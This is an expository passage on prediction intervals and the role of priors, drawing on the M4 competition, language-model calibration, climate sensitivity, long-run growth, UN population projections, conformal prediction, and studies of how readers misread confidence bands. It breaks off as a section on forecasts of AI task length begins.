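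For an upper limit that 97.5% of outcomes should stay below, the pinball loss is 0.975 for each unit by which an outcome is above the limit and 0.025 for each unit by which it is below. Raising the limit slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 0.975 for every outcome above it and increases the loss at a rate of 0.025 for every outcome below it. These effects balance when 2.5% of outcomes are above the limit, so training pushes the limit to that point. For the lower limit, the two weights are swapped. Adding the two losses and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score, so a network trained this way learns to do well on the measure that M4 used.

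The second-placed entry, FFORMA, took a weighted average of the intervals from several forecasting methods, choosing the weights to give the right coverage without unnecessary width. On the data from the first and third competitions, Makridakis and colleagues found that its 95% intervals covered 94.5% of outcomes on average, far better than the standard models.

Castle and colleagues, who also entered, used a simpler method. They withheld the most recent part of each series, forecast it, and set the width of their 90% intervals so that about 90% of the withheld values fell inside. Their overall coverage in the competition was within one percentage point of 90%, but it was almost five points off for hourly series. After the competition, they switched to the standard formula with an added term that widens the interval, and again withheld data to choose the size of that term.

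All three methods learned the width from errors on data that the model had not seen, so the width allowed for the usual sources of error, including wrong models and changes in the process. They could do this because M4 supplied thousands of similar series. A forecaster with one short series cannot measure errors this way, and correct average coverage does not guarantee correct coverage for any particular series. M4 was also a mild test of sudden shocks because its series end at different dates, so an event like the fall in oil prices would affect only some of the forecasts. Castle and colleagues found that coverage varied more than they had expected when they moved the start date of their forecasts.

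### Intervals from language models

Intervals based on judgment, like those from formulas, tend to be too narrow. Chatfield notes that people are generally overconfident about their forecasts, and large language models have recently shown a similar pattern. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 news articles, all published before September 2025.

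None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most of them when it was above 100,000.

The models gave wider intervals on questions where their central estimates were further off, but not wide enough. Sonnet 4.5's intervals were relatively wide, yet they covered only 68% of the answers. Qin and Andriushchenko also calculated the interval score on the logarithms of the answers, so that questions with very large answers would not dominate the average. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4, 74.6% against 75.3%, but had a clearly better score because its intervals were better placed.

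More reasoning helped some models. Raising the effort setting from low to high increased Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since the test may be better calibrated.

Users of these intervals can correct them as the M4 entrants did, by comparing past intervals with outcomes and widening the next ones. If the errors on the logarithmic scale were normal and centred on the forecast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, and DeepSeek v3.2's about 1.9 times. Questions with very large answers would need a larger correction.

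## Forecasts that follow their priors, from 2005

Forecasters who have thousands of past outcomes can use them to correct their bands. Those forecasting the next fifty years have almost no outcomes to check against, so a prior can narrow the band for decades before anyone finds out whether the prior was right. Researchers have argued in print over such priors in climate science, economics and demography.

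### Climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It is a fixed but unknown quantity, like the slope of a trend, so ranges for it are credible intervals and include no noise.

*Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) showed that estimates of climate sensitivity depend critically on the investigators' priors. The 5–95% range was 1.2 to 11.8 °C with a prior spread evenly over climate sensitivity, but 1.2 to 5.2 °C with a prior suited to forecasting warming in this century.

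A prior that is even over one quantity is uneven over another. After carbon dioxide doubles, the planet warms until it radiates away the extra heat, so the sensitivity is

S = F/λ

Here F is the extra heating, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the additional heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. An even prior on S from 0 to 20 °C puts half its probability above 10 °C, where λ ranges only from 0.2 to 0.4.

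Suppose, for illustration, that measurements put λ at 1.33 with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.4. Three flat priors then give different answers:

| Prior spread evenly over | Median of S | 5–95% range of S | Chance that S exceeds 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 3.0 °C | 2.0 to 5.9 °C | 5% |
| S, from 0 to 10 °C | 3.8 °C | 2.3 to 8.2 °C | 17% |
| S, from 0 to 20 °C | 4.0 °C | 2.3 to 13.3 °C | 25% |

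The lower limit hardly moves, but the upper limit more than doubles. Sensitivities of 10 °C and 20 °C correspond to λ values of 0.4 and 0.2. These values differ by only half a standard error, so the measurements can barely distinguish them, and the probability of each depends largely on the prior. Flat priors are not neutral in general, although they gave the ordinary regression band for a straight line.

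The climate scientists James Annan and Julia Hargreaves sent the journal a comment on Frame's paper. In his blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006), Annan agrees with the paper's demonstration that the same weak evidence can support quite different conclusions, but he and Hargreaves disagreed about the uniform prior. A uniform prior from 0 to 20 °C implies a 70% chance, before any measurement, that climate sensitivity exceeds 6 °C, which few climate scientists would accept.

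Their later paper calls the properties of the uniform prior unacceptable, according to the abstract reproduced in Curry (2011), *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, the upper 95% limit for climate sensitivity was close to 4 °C and certainly well below 6 °C. Skeptical Science quotes their conclusion that the "long fat tail" of high estimates "simply disappears". That conclusion also depends on a prior, since theirs gave high sensitivities little probability.

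The dispute mattered because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had relied on uniform priors in its 2007 assessment. Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, blamed that choice for the assessment's very high upper bounds.

In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity by combining evidence from the physics of feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century and ancient climates. Their main calculation used a prior spread evenly over the feedbacks and gave a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. A prior spread evenly over the sensitivity raised the upper limit by 1 °C, to 5.7 °C. In Frame's example the choice of prior changed the limit by more than 6 °C, and it mattered less here because the evidence was stronger.

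Lewis reworked Sherwood's assessment in 2022 with priors computed from the mathematics of the measurements, and the 5–95% range fell to 1.55–3.2 °C. Lewis also changed the statistical method and several inputs, so the priors account for only part of the difference.

### Economic growth decades ahead

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, forecast averages, such as average US growth over the next 25 years. Averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual years. If shocks to the growth rate fade quickly, the half-width of the interval is

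t × s × √(1/T + 1/h)

T is the length of the record, h is the number of years to be averaged, s is the long-run standard deviation of growth, and t is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution. The band narrows as h increases because a longer average contains less noise. But if shocks to the growth rate persist, the future average can drift away from the past one and the band can widen.

The persistence of these shocks is therefore crucial, but a short record gives little evidence of it, since sixty years of data contain only about six ten-year cycles. Müller and Watson reduced each record to its average and 12 numbers that measure its slow movements, and ignored the faster ones. They described persistence with a parameter d. When d is zero, shocks to growth fade quickly, and when d is one, the growth rate drifts like a random walk. Their Bayesian intervals used a prior spread evenly over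 d from −0.4 to 1.

#### Why Bayesian intervals can miss too often

A 90% Bayesian prediction interval covers 90% of outcomes on average over the prior. If half the prior's probability is on cases where the interval covers 99% and half on cases where it covers 81%, the average is 90%. A forecaster facing the second case will miss 19% of the time, almost twice the stated 10%.

Müller and Watson found this pattern for forecasts half as long as the record. Their Bayesian 90% intervals covered 94% of simulated outcomes when growth had no persistence, and 81% in the least favourable case. The intervals were a compromise between possible values of d, so they were too wide for some and too narrow for others.

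They then widened the intervals to guarantee at least 90% coverage for every kind of persistence in a broader family of models:

1. Start with the Bayesian interval.
2. Find the mixture of persistence patterns that makes coverage hardest to achieve, which statisticians call the least favourable distribution.
3. Add the future values that are most plausible under that mixture, relative to the cost of a longer interval, until coverage reaches 90% in every case.

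The final set always contains the Bayesian one. Without this requirement, a procedure with correct coverage can produce very short or even empty intervals for some samples, like the deliberately absurd 50% procedure of Morey and colleagues. The requirement makes the set somewhat wider and raises average coverage over the prior from 90% to 94%.

For US real GDP per person, with data from 1947 to 2014, the 90% intervals for average yearly growth were:

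| Years ahead | Bayesian interval | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% to 3.7% | 0.3% to 3.7% |
| 25 | 0.7% to 3.0% | −0.3% to 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.8% to 2.8% | −0.6% to 2.9% |
| 75 | 0.9% to 2.7% | −0.9% to 3.2% |

Most of the widening is downward, because growth was slow at the end of the record and persistent shocks could keep it slow. The Bayesian interval for income per person after 75 years runs from 2 to 7.4 times its starting level, while the widened interval runs from about half to almost 11 times that level.

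Müller and Watson also forecast the average interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills over 130 trading days, using data from the previous 260 days. The 90% Bayesian intervals contained 73% of outcomes, and the widened intervals contained 85%. Intervals that assumed no persistence contained 24%.

Neither kind of interval protects against a large, lasting change in volatility. Müller and Watson calculated a 67% interval from US growth between 1901 and 1946, assuming that shocks to growth faded quickly. The interval for average growth over the next 46 years was 0.1% to 3.7%, and actual growth averaged 2.1%. With the much lower volatility of the post-war economy, the interval would have been 1.3% to 2.4%.

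Uncertainty about persistence affects the central forecast too. *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence* shows that forecasts necessarily become more persistent at long horizons and overreact to recent news. Suppose the share of a shock that survives each year is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 50% or 95%. The forecaster expects 72.5% of the shock to remain after one year and 30% after ten. If the share were known to be 72.5%, only 4% would remain after ten years. At long horizons, almost all of the expected effect comes from the possibility that the share is 95%.

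#### The Cleveland Fed's test

Lunsford and West (2024), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested 68% intervals on 136 series from up to 18 countries, each covering roughly 150 years. They started with 48 years of data, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. They included Müller and Watson's Bayesian intervals with the even prior on d, but not the widened ones. The table gives the median coverage across series, which would be 68% for a calibrated model.

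| Model | Series that return to an average: 10, 25, 50 years | Persistent series: 10, 25, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent yearly values | 50%, 42%, 27% | 13%, 9%, 4% |
| Shocks fade at a constant rate | 70%, 66%, 54% | 55%, 40%, 31% |
| Müller and Watson, unknown d | 73%, 67%, 58% | 56%, 39%, 33% |
| Random walk | 95%, 98%, 100% | 70%, 72%, 78% |

Müller and Watson's model did well at 10- and 25-year horizons for series that return to an average, such as GDP growth and inflation. A random walk did better for persistent series, such as interest rates and real exchange rates, so an even prior over persistence did not remove the need to choose a suitable model.

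Lunsford and West tested 68% intervals because 150 years of data still provide too few tail outcomes to test 90% or 95% intervals. They concluded that no model was well calibrated at 50 years. Even the random walk, with median coverage of 78% on persistent series, had coverage ranging from 44% to 89% across the middle half of the samples. A single series has room for only two 50-year forecasts that do not overlap, so the test cannot measure coverage at that horizon precisely.

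### Population and priors learned from other countries

Demographers have a better source for a prior, because many countries have already gone through similar changes. The United Nations used to publish a central population projection with high and low versions, which assumed half a child more or less per woman and had no probabilities attached. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes a method that produces prediction intervals instead.

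The method starts from the *total fertility rate*, the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. Fertility usually falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches about two children. The curve for this decline has five parameters for each country, but most countries have at most 12 five-year observations, so estimating each country separately would be unstable.

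Raftery and colleagues assume instead that every country's parameters come from one "world" distribution, which they estimate from all the countries together. In this *hierarchical* model, the world distribution acts as the prior for each country, and its width reflects how much countries differ. The longer and clearer a country's record, the more its estimates follow its own data rather than staying close to those of other countries. The researchers then simulate 2,000 possible futures for fertility and for life expectancy in each country, and use standard population accounting to turn them into prediction intervals.

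The same idea applies to the analyst who studied similar products and expected the eight-value series to grow by 0.85 ± 0.03 doublings a year. Suppose the analyst studied 20 products whose growth rates had an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The average is then known to within 0.13/√20, or about 0.03, but the next product's growth rate can differ from the average by much more, so its prior should have a standard deviation of about 0.13. Using 0.03 confuses the uncertainty of an average with the scatter of individual cases, the same mistake as reading a confidence band as a prediction band. The marginal likelihood of the eight values also favoured about 0.13, which gave the wider forecast of 12.7 ± 1.5 doublings for year 13.

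#### How well the projections have held

Raftery and colleagues estimated the model on data from 1950 to 1990, projected population in 159 countries for 1990 to 2010, and reported that the intervals were reasonably well calibrated. In a separate test, Raftery, Chunn and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries*, fitted the model to data from 1950 to 1995 and forecast life expectancy over the next ten years. The 80% intervals contained about 80% of the outcomes.

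These tests provide much stronger evidence than a single forecast, but they reach only 10 and 20 years ahead, while the published projections go to 2100. For Egypt, the 80% interval for the 2100 population is 96 to 184 million. *Evaluating Probabilistic Demographic Forecasts*, a conference paper from 2020, identified no earlier study that had used scoring rules to check probabilistic population forecasts published years earlier. Previous evaluations had used withheld past data.

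The intervals also depend on which uncertainties the model includes. The early version treated future migration as known. Azose, Ševčíková and Raftery (2016), in *Probabilistic Population Projections with Migration Uncertainty*, added uncertainty about migration, which made the intervals for Northern America and Europe more than 70% wider but barely changed those for Africa, Asia and the world.

#### Where judgment remains

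A prior learned from other countries is useful only if the country being forecast resembles them. For countries that had completed the fall in fertility, the original model assumed a slow recovery towards 2.1 children per woman, roughly the level that keeps a population stable. *Probabilistic Projections of the TFR for All Countries* estimated the speed of that recovery from 52 observations in 20 countries, but fixed the long-run average at 2.1. The model's 80% interval for the distant future is 1.83 to 2.37 children per woman for every country.

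Basten, Coleman and Gu objected that this assumption rested largely on European experience and might not apply to East Asia. Raftery and colleagues responded by letting each country have its own long-run level, drawn from a world distribution. They capped the world average at 2.1, because critics had argued only that the earlier figure was too high. Among the 21 countries that had by then reached this stage, only Singapore's projection changed much, with its long-run level falling from 2.1 to 1.5. Singapore's actual fertility rate fell from 1.15 in 2010 to 0.97 in 2023, further below both levels.

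*Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* credits the UN models with reducing the need for expert judgment, but they did not eliminate it. Castanheira, Pelletier and Ribeiro (2017), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Bayesian Framework for Projecting Life Expectancy*, report that UN staff had adjusted the priors for close to 30% of countries in the 2015 projections because the results looked too high or too low. For Guinea, India, Mali and Senegal, the upper limits for life expectancy in 2100 had matched or exceeded those for countries such as Japan and Switzerland.

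For the 2017 projections, the UN changed the priors for all countries and removed 131 of 2,502 five-year changes in life expectancy from the data. Of these, 111 were declines caused by wars, epidemics and other crises, and 20 were unusually large gains. Most countries had regained the lost years, so the declines were weak evidence of their long-run trend. But such crises can happen again, and a model fitted without them will tend to understate the chance of a bad outcome.

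### Showing how much the prior matters

The simplest way to check how much a forecast depends on its priors is to refit the model with other reasonable priors and publish all the results. Sherwood and colleagues did this for climate sensitivity, and Castanheira and colleagues did it for life expectancy. Among other tests, Castanheira and colleagues varied the long-run limit on gains in countries where people already live long. The UN's prior allowed at most 1.3 years per decade, while the original model's allowed 2.3. A country that gained at the limit for 85 years would add 11 years of life expectancy under the UN's prior and 20 under the original one. Refitting shows only the effects of the priors that were tried.

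Robust Bayesian analysis uses a set of priors instead of a single one. *Robust Bayesian uncertainty analysis of climate system properties* (2007) updated a set of priors for climate sensitivity with the same data and calculated the highest and lowest resulting probabilities that the sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. It found that prior assumptions substantially influenced the tails.

The eight yearly values can illustrate such bounds. If the prior for the slope has a standard deviation of 0.03 and is centred anywhere between 0.85 and 1.15, the probability that the value in year 13 exceeds 14 doublings ranges from about one in 7,000 to 57%. A flat prior gives 12%. The range depends on the set of priors, and allowing every possible prior would give bounds of 0% and 100%.

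#### Power-scaling

Refitting a large model many times can be slow. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a faster diagnostic in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2024). It slightly strengthens or weakens the prior and measures how much the posterior moves:

1. Fit the model once and draw a few thousand values of its parameters from the posterior.
2. Raise the prior density to a power α. A power of 2 counts the prior twice, and a power of 0.5 counts it half.
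3. Reweight the existing draws instead of refitting. Each draw gets a weight equal to its prior density raised to the power α − 1. Check that a handful of draws do not carry most of the weight, which would make the result unreliable.
4. Measure the distance between the original and reweighted posteriors for powers close to 1, expressed as a rate per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest 0.05 as a warning level. For a normal posterior, this corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.
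5. Do the same with the *likelihood*, the part of the model that carries the information in the data.

If changing the prior shifts the posterior but changing the likelihood hardly does, the prior is dominating weak data. If changing either one shifts the posterior, the prior and the data may conflict.

For a normal prior, raising the density to the power α multiplies its precision by α, so the precision-weighting rule gives the answer without simulation. The analyst with the 0.85 ± 0.03 prior has a posterior slope of 0.870 with a standard deviation of 0.028. Counting the prior twice lowers the slope to 0.861, a third of a standard deviation. Counting the data twice raises it to 0.885, more than half a standard deviation. The diagnostic would therefore indicate a possible conflict between the prior and the data.

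Power-scaling makes small changes around the chosen prior, so it does not show how far the forecast would move under a very different one. Counting the prior twice changes the year 13 forecast only from 11.89 ± 1.14 to 11.81 ± 1.09 doublings, which looks reassuring if the analyst tests only the forecast, but removing the prior gives 13.0 ± 1.65.

The diagnostic also misses two kinds of prior influence. A uniform density raised to any power is still uniform, so the diagnostic would have shown no influence from the uniform priors on climate sensitivity. Fitting a straight line gives curvature zero prior probability, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the diagnostic cannot detect the influence of that choice either. Detecting either influence requires refitting with a different prior or model.

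### Intervals without a prior

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, sets the width of an interval from past forecast errors. It does not require a prior, a correct model or an assumption about the shape of the errors. Castle and colleagues used a closely related method in the M4 competition.

Suppose a forecaster has recorded the sizes of 19 forecast errors, all on values that were not used to fit the model. If these errors and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely, the next one has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. An interval that extends either side of the next forecast by the largest past error therefore contains the outcome at least 95% of the time.

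If n past errors are sorted from smallest to largest and the permitted miss rate is α, the half-width is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A bad model still gets correct coverage, but its large errors make its intervals wide.

The number of past errors limits the confidence level a finite interval can have, and a 95% interval needs at least 19 errors. Fitting a line to the first four of the eight yearly values and testing it on the other four gives four errors, of 0.0, 1.0, 0.3 and 1.4 doublings, so the highest level available is 80%.

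These errors are not exchangeable because they do not come from the same distribution. The line was fitted to years 1 to 4, and its expected error grows with the lead time. By the formula for a single observation, the standard error is 1.7 times as large in year 8 as in year 5.

In a random walk the difference is larger. Suppose a forecaster with seven past yearly changes applies the 95% limit for one-year-ahead errors to a five-year-ahead forecast. The five-year-ahead errors would have a standard deviation 2.7 times that of the one-year-ahead errors, so the interval would contain the outcome only 53% of the time.

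Collecting errors at the right lead time removes this mismatch but requires much more data. Nineteen five-year forecasts that do not overlap need 95 years of data, and the forecaster has to assume that errors from early in that period resemble future ones. If growth speeds up after the last observation, a straight line will miss in the same direction year after year, and ranking past errors will not reveal this. Pooling many similar series, as in M4, supplies more errors, but one shock can affect all the series.

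In 2023 Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues extended the method to data that are not exchangeable. They showed how much coverage can fall when the data change over time, and proposed giving recent errors more weight. The possible loss depends on how much past errors differ from the future one, which a forecaster extrapolating a trend does not know.

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a method that adjusts the width of a prediction interval after every outcome. For a 95% target, each miss widens the next interval by lowering its allowed miss rate, and each hit raises that rate by one nineteenth as much. The adjustments balance when one outcome in 20 is a miss, so coverage approaches 95% over a long run however the series behaves. In 2025 Sophia Sun and Rose Yu combined this kind of adjustment with a model that predicts which state a series is in, so that the width can respond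 to sudden changes.

Adjustment requires regular outcomes. A company that forecasts daily sales learns within a day whether its interval contained the actual figure, but someone who forecasts the level of a trend fifteen years ahead must wait fifteen years to learn anything about the error at that lead time.

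## How readers mistake one band for the other, from 2012

Even when a band is calculated correctly, people can misread it by taking a range for the trend as a range for individual outcomes. Researchers have measured how often this happens among economists, the general public and medical professionals, usually by showing people the same result in different displays and comparing their judgments.

### Economists and regression tables

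Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The illusion of predictability*, asked 257 academic economists to judge individual outcomes from a fitted line. Their working paper, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), describes the survey in detail. The line came from 1,000 invented observations that linked a payoff to a costly choice:

payoff = 0.32 + 1.001 × choice + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 29, while the standard error of the slope was 0.033. With 1,000 observations, the prediction band is about 32 times as wide as the confidence band in the middle of the data.

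One group saw the results as most economics journals print them, in a table of coefficients, standard errors and R², the share of the variance in payoffs that the line accounts for. A reader has to work out the size of the noise from these figures. Soyer and Hogarth checked 111 articles with linear regressions in four leading journals and found that fewer than 10% reported the size of the noise.

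In the first question, the economists had to find the smallest choice that gives a 95% chance of a positive payoff. In 5% of cases, noise puts the payoff more than 1.645 × 29, or about 48, below the line, so the answer is about 47. Of the economists who saw only the table, 72% answered with a number below 10, and most of those thought any small positive choice would do. A choice of 10 gives a 64% chance of a positive payoff.

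The next table shows how many economists were badly wrong on three questions. Badly wrong means an answer below 10 on the first two and above 80% on the third. Each cell gives the figure for the data described above, with an R² of 0.50, followed by the figure for noisier data with an R² of 0.25.

| Question | Correct answer | Regression table only | Table, scatter plot and size of noise | Scatter plot only |
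|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest choice with a 95% chance of a positive payoff | 47 / 82 | 72% / 67% | 61% / 41% | 3% / 7% |
| Smallest choice with a 95% chance of beating someone who chose zero | 67 / 116 | 68% / 70% | 67% / 47% | 3% / 15% |
| Chance that a choice of 1 pays more than the lower limit of the slope's 95% confidence interval | 51% / 51% | 60% / 63% | 63% / 49% | 9% / 7% |

The third question shows the confusion most directly. The confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.936 to 1.067, and most economists thought someone who chose 1 was very likely to get more than 0.936. The average payoff is very likely to be above that, but one person's payoff is so noisy that the chance is barely better than even.

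Nearly all the economists correctly answered a fourth question, which asked for the chance that a choice of 1 yields more than 1.001, the estimated slope. The answer is about 50%. Someone who ignores the noise would also say 50%, because 1.001 is in the middle of the confidence interval, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the economists accounted for the noise.

Adding a scatter plot and the size of the noise to the table helped a little with the first data set and more with the noisier one, but about half the economists still ignored the noise. Economists who saw only the scatter plot did far better. They finished in about six minutes on average, compared with about eleven for those who saw only the table, but most complained that they had too little information and could only guess.

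Only 9% of the economists whom Soyer and Hogarth invited completed the survey, and each group had between 36 and 49 members. People who opened the survey were also somewhat more likely to finish it if they saw only the plot. That could explain a small difference between the groups, but hardly a fall from 72% to 3%. Among economists who saw a table, neither professors nor frequent users of regression did consistently better than the rest. Econometricians did better, with 51% giving accurate answers compared with 35% overall.

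### Renting a better boulder

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) ran a similar test on the general public in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. They recruited 2,400 people online for each of two experiments and analysed the answers of those who passed an attention check, 1,743 in the first and 1,830 in the second.

Participants imagined sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, with a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars" for the longer slide. They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Slides with either boulder had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so a player using the special one would win 57% of the time. A player who cared only about average winnings would pay up to 17.5 Ice Dollars for it, which is 250 × (0.57 − 0.50).

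Every participant saw a chart of the average distance slid by a standard boulder and a special one, based on 1,000 slides of each. For some, the bars around the averages were 95% confidence intervals, about 99 to 101 metres for the standard boulder and 103 to 105 for the special one. For others, they were prediction intervals, about 70 to 130 metres and 74 to 134. Each chart had a caption explaining the intervals.

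People who saw confidence intervals thought they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw prediction intervals estimated 67% and offered 50. Prediction intervals reduced the error in the judged chance of winning by about two thirds and the overpayment by about half. Both groups' offers may be too high because the slider for entering them started at 250, but that would not explain the difference between the groups.

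Some participants had a longer caption that gave both kinds of interval, though the chart still showed only one. People with the confidence-interval chart then offered 72, and people with the prediction-interval chart offered 54. The gap between the groups had shrunk, partly because people with the prediction-interval chart offered slightly more once they had also read about the confidence interval.

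### From a narrow band to a narrow range of outcomes

The bars in the confidence-interval chart are far from overlapping. If they showed where individual slides land, the special boulder would win almost every time. Many participants seem to have read them that way. In the second experiment, the most common estimates of its chance of winning were close to 100% among people who saw confidence intervals.

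That experiment also asked participants to show where they expected 100 slides of each boulder to land, by placing balls in 20 distance bins. They placed the averages correctly whichever chart they had seen, but people who had seen confidence intervals underestimated how much the slides would vary. Their distributions had an average standard deviation of about 11 metres, compared with about 17.5 for people who had seen prediction intervals and a true value of 15.3. The average error was smaller than it would have been if they had read the confidence intervals as prediction intervals, because an interval two metres wide would then imply a standard deviation of about half a metre.

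The chart's scale explains part of the effect. The axis ran from 99 to 105 metres for confidence intervals and from 70 to 130 for prediction intervals, so a four-metre difference looked ten times as large on the confidence interval chart. When Hofman and colleagues drew the confidence intervals on the wider axis, offers fell from 88 to 70 Ice Dollars, halfway to the 52 that people offered after seeing prediction intervals. However, participants still judged the slides to be more alike than they were.

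A mark at the average could also draw attention away from the uncertainty. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four types of uncertainty display with and without such a mark, and found that it biased estimates and decisions only slightly. The mark therefore seems to matter less than what the band covers. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects*, a Decision Science News blog post about the boulder experiments, describes the error as people confusing "a well-estimated mean with a certain outcome".

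Both studies used large samples, which make confidence intervals narrow. With 1,000 observations per group, the prediction intervals in the boulder game were about 32 times as wide as the confidence intervals. The same misreading would cause a smaller error in a forecast based on a short record, where the two bands are closer in width. Neither study tested a chart of a trend extended into the future.

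### Experts, and studies since 2023

Hofman and colleagues left open whether scientists make the same mistake. In 2023, *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reported three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the average, the scatter of individual outcomes, or both.

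The experts also significantly overestimated treatment effects when they saw only the uncertainty of the average. Showing both kinds of uncertainty made their judgments more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that participants' other impressions of the results, such as how credible or important they seemed, stayed about the same on average when the wide band was added.

Research since then supports the finding that training offers limited protection. In one study described in a 2026 review by Lytsy and colleagues, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognized that six statements about a confidence interval were all false, and experience made almost no difference. Most studies in the review tested other misreadings, such as treating the interval as a forecast of the next study's average, so they are only indirect evidence on whether readers mistake it for a range of individual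 outcomes.

*Not a panacea*, a 2026 study of medical students, found that they often assumed statistically significant results were clinically relevant and indicated large effects. Including descriptive statistics and effect sizes in the abstracts did not solve the problem. The study recommends reporting the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive a treatment for one more of them to benefit. This number is based on individual outcomes, so it may help for the same reason as a prediction interval.

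### When the confidence band is the right display

Participants in the boulder experiments were asked about a single slide, but Hofman and colleagues note that a policymaker may care about the average over a large group. If the prize went to the player with the longer average slide, the special boulder would win 57% of the time with one slide each, 72% with ten and 97% with a hundred. With 1,000 slides each, it would win almost every time, which is the impression the confidence intervals give.

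The same applies to forecasts. If a company takes k independent readings in a future year and needs only their average, the noise variance falls from σ² to σ²/k, and the forecast variance falls from σ²(1 + L) to σ²(1/k + L). For the eight yearly values, the 95% half-width in year 9 is 1.55 doublings for a single reading, 1.03 for the average of ten and 0.95 for the trend itself. A forecaster who plans around the average of many readings can therefore use a band almost as narrow as the confidence band.

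Prediction bands alone also don't show whether the four-metre difference between the boulders is real. The intervals from 70 to 130 metres and from 74 to 134 would look nearly the same after 100 slides of each boulder as after 100,000. Confidence intervals do show whether the difference is real, and they prevent some errors that come with p-values. In one Australian study in the review by Lytsy and colleagues, 39% of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when it came with a significance test, but only 13% did so when it came with a confidence interval.

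One compromise is to show both bands on the same chart, but this is awkward with large samples because a two-metre confidence interval is barely visible on a 60-metre axis. Hofman and colleagues used two separate charts for most of their results, though they thought this would be a burden if every paper did it. Both bands are easier to show together in trend forecasts from short records, because their widths are similar.

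Another option is to show individual outcomes. In the second boulder experiment, some people watched an animation in which each frame showed one random slide of each boulder. They offered 49 Ice Dollars, about the same as people who saw prediction intervals. The economists in Soyer and Hogarth's survey disliked having only a plot, so for readers who also want the statistics, Soyer and Hogarth suggest linking to an online simulation that shows how outcomes vary.

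Forecasters can do something similar by drawing many simulated futures. According to *Recording and communicating uncertainty in science*, studies of hurricane forecasts have found that non-experts understand the uncertainty better from many possible paths than from a summary band. But people can give too much weight to a single path that hits a place they care about, especially when there are few paths, such as nine instead of 33. For a trend forecast, each simulated future also has to include the noise around the trend, or readers may mistake uncertainty about the trend for the full range of likely outcomes.

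### What to write on the chart

Readers cannot tell which quantity a shaded band or an error bar shows just by looking at it. A review of *Nature Methods* in 2012, which Hofman and colleagues cite, found that 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation. Stoczynski, Zis and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, showed 3,506 students a bar chart with unlabelled error bars and asked what the bars meant. The answers included standard deviations, standard errors, the highest and lowest values, and measurement mistakes. Students in upper-level courses gave much the same answers as beginners.

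A forecaster should therefore name the quantity on the chart itself, next to the band. "95% interval" is not enough, and "95% confidence interval" will not help readers who think it covers future outcomes. For the eight yearly values, a label could read:

> The dark band is the 95% confidence interval for the trend, about 265 to 990 units in year 9. The light band is the 95% prediction interval for a single year's figure, about 175 to 1,500 units. Each percentage applies to one year at a time. Both bands assume that growth continues at a constant rate and that one year's noise does not carry over into the next.

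The last sentence covers the uncertainties the bands leave out, which matter most at long lead times. If only the dark band appears, the label should add that individual years will often fall outside it.

If the band depends on an informative prior, the label should also state the prior and the interval without it, so readers can see how much the prior contributes.

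## Forecasts of AI task length, 2025 and 2026

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, charts the length of tasks AI models can complete against the models' release dates. Forecasters extend the chart's trend line to predict when AI will be able to do months or years of work. The record is short, each point on it is uncertain, and the shape of the trend is in dispute.

The forecasts use the *task-length horizon*, which METR calls the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually works several times faster.

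### From task results to a trend line

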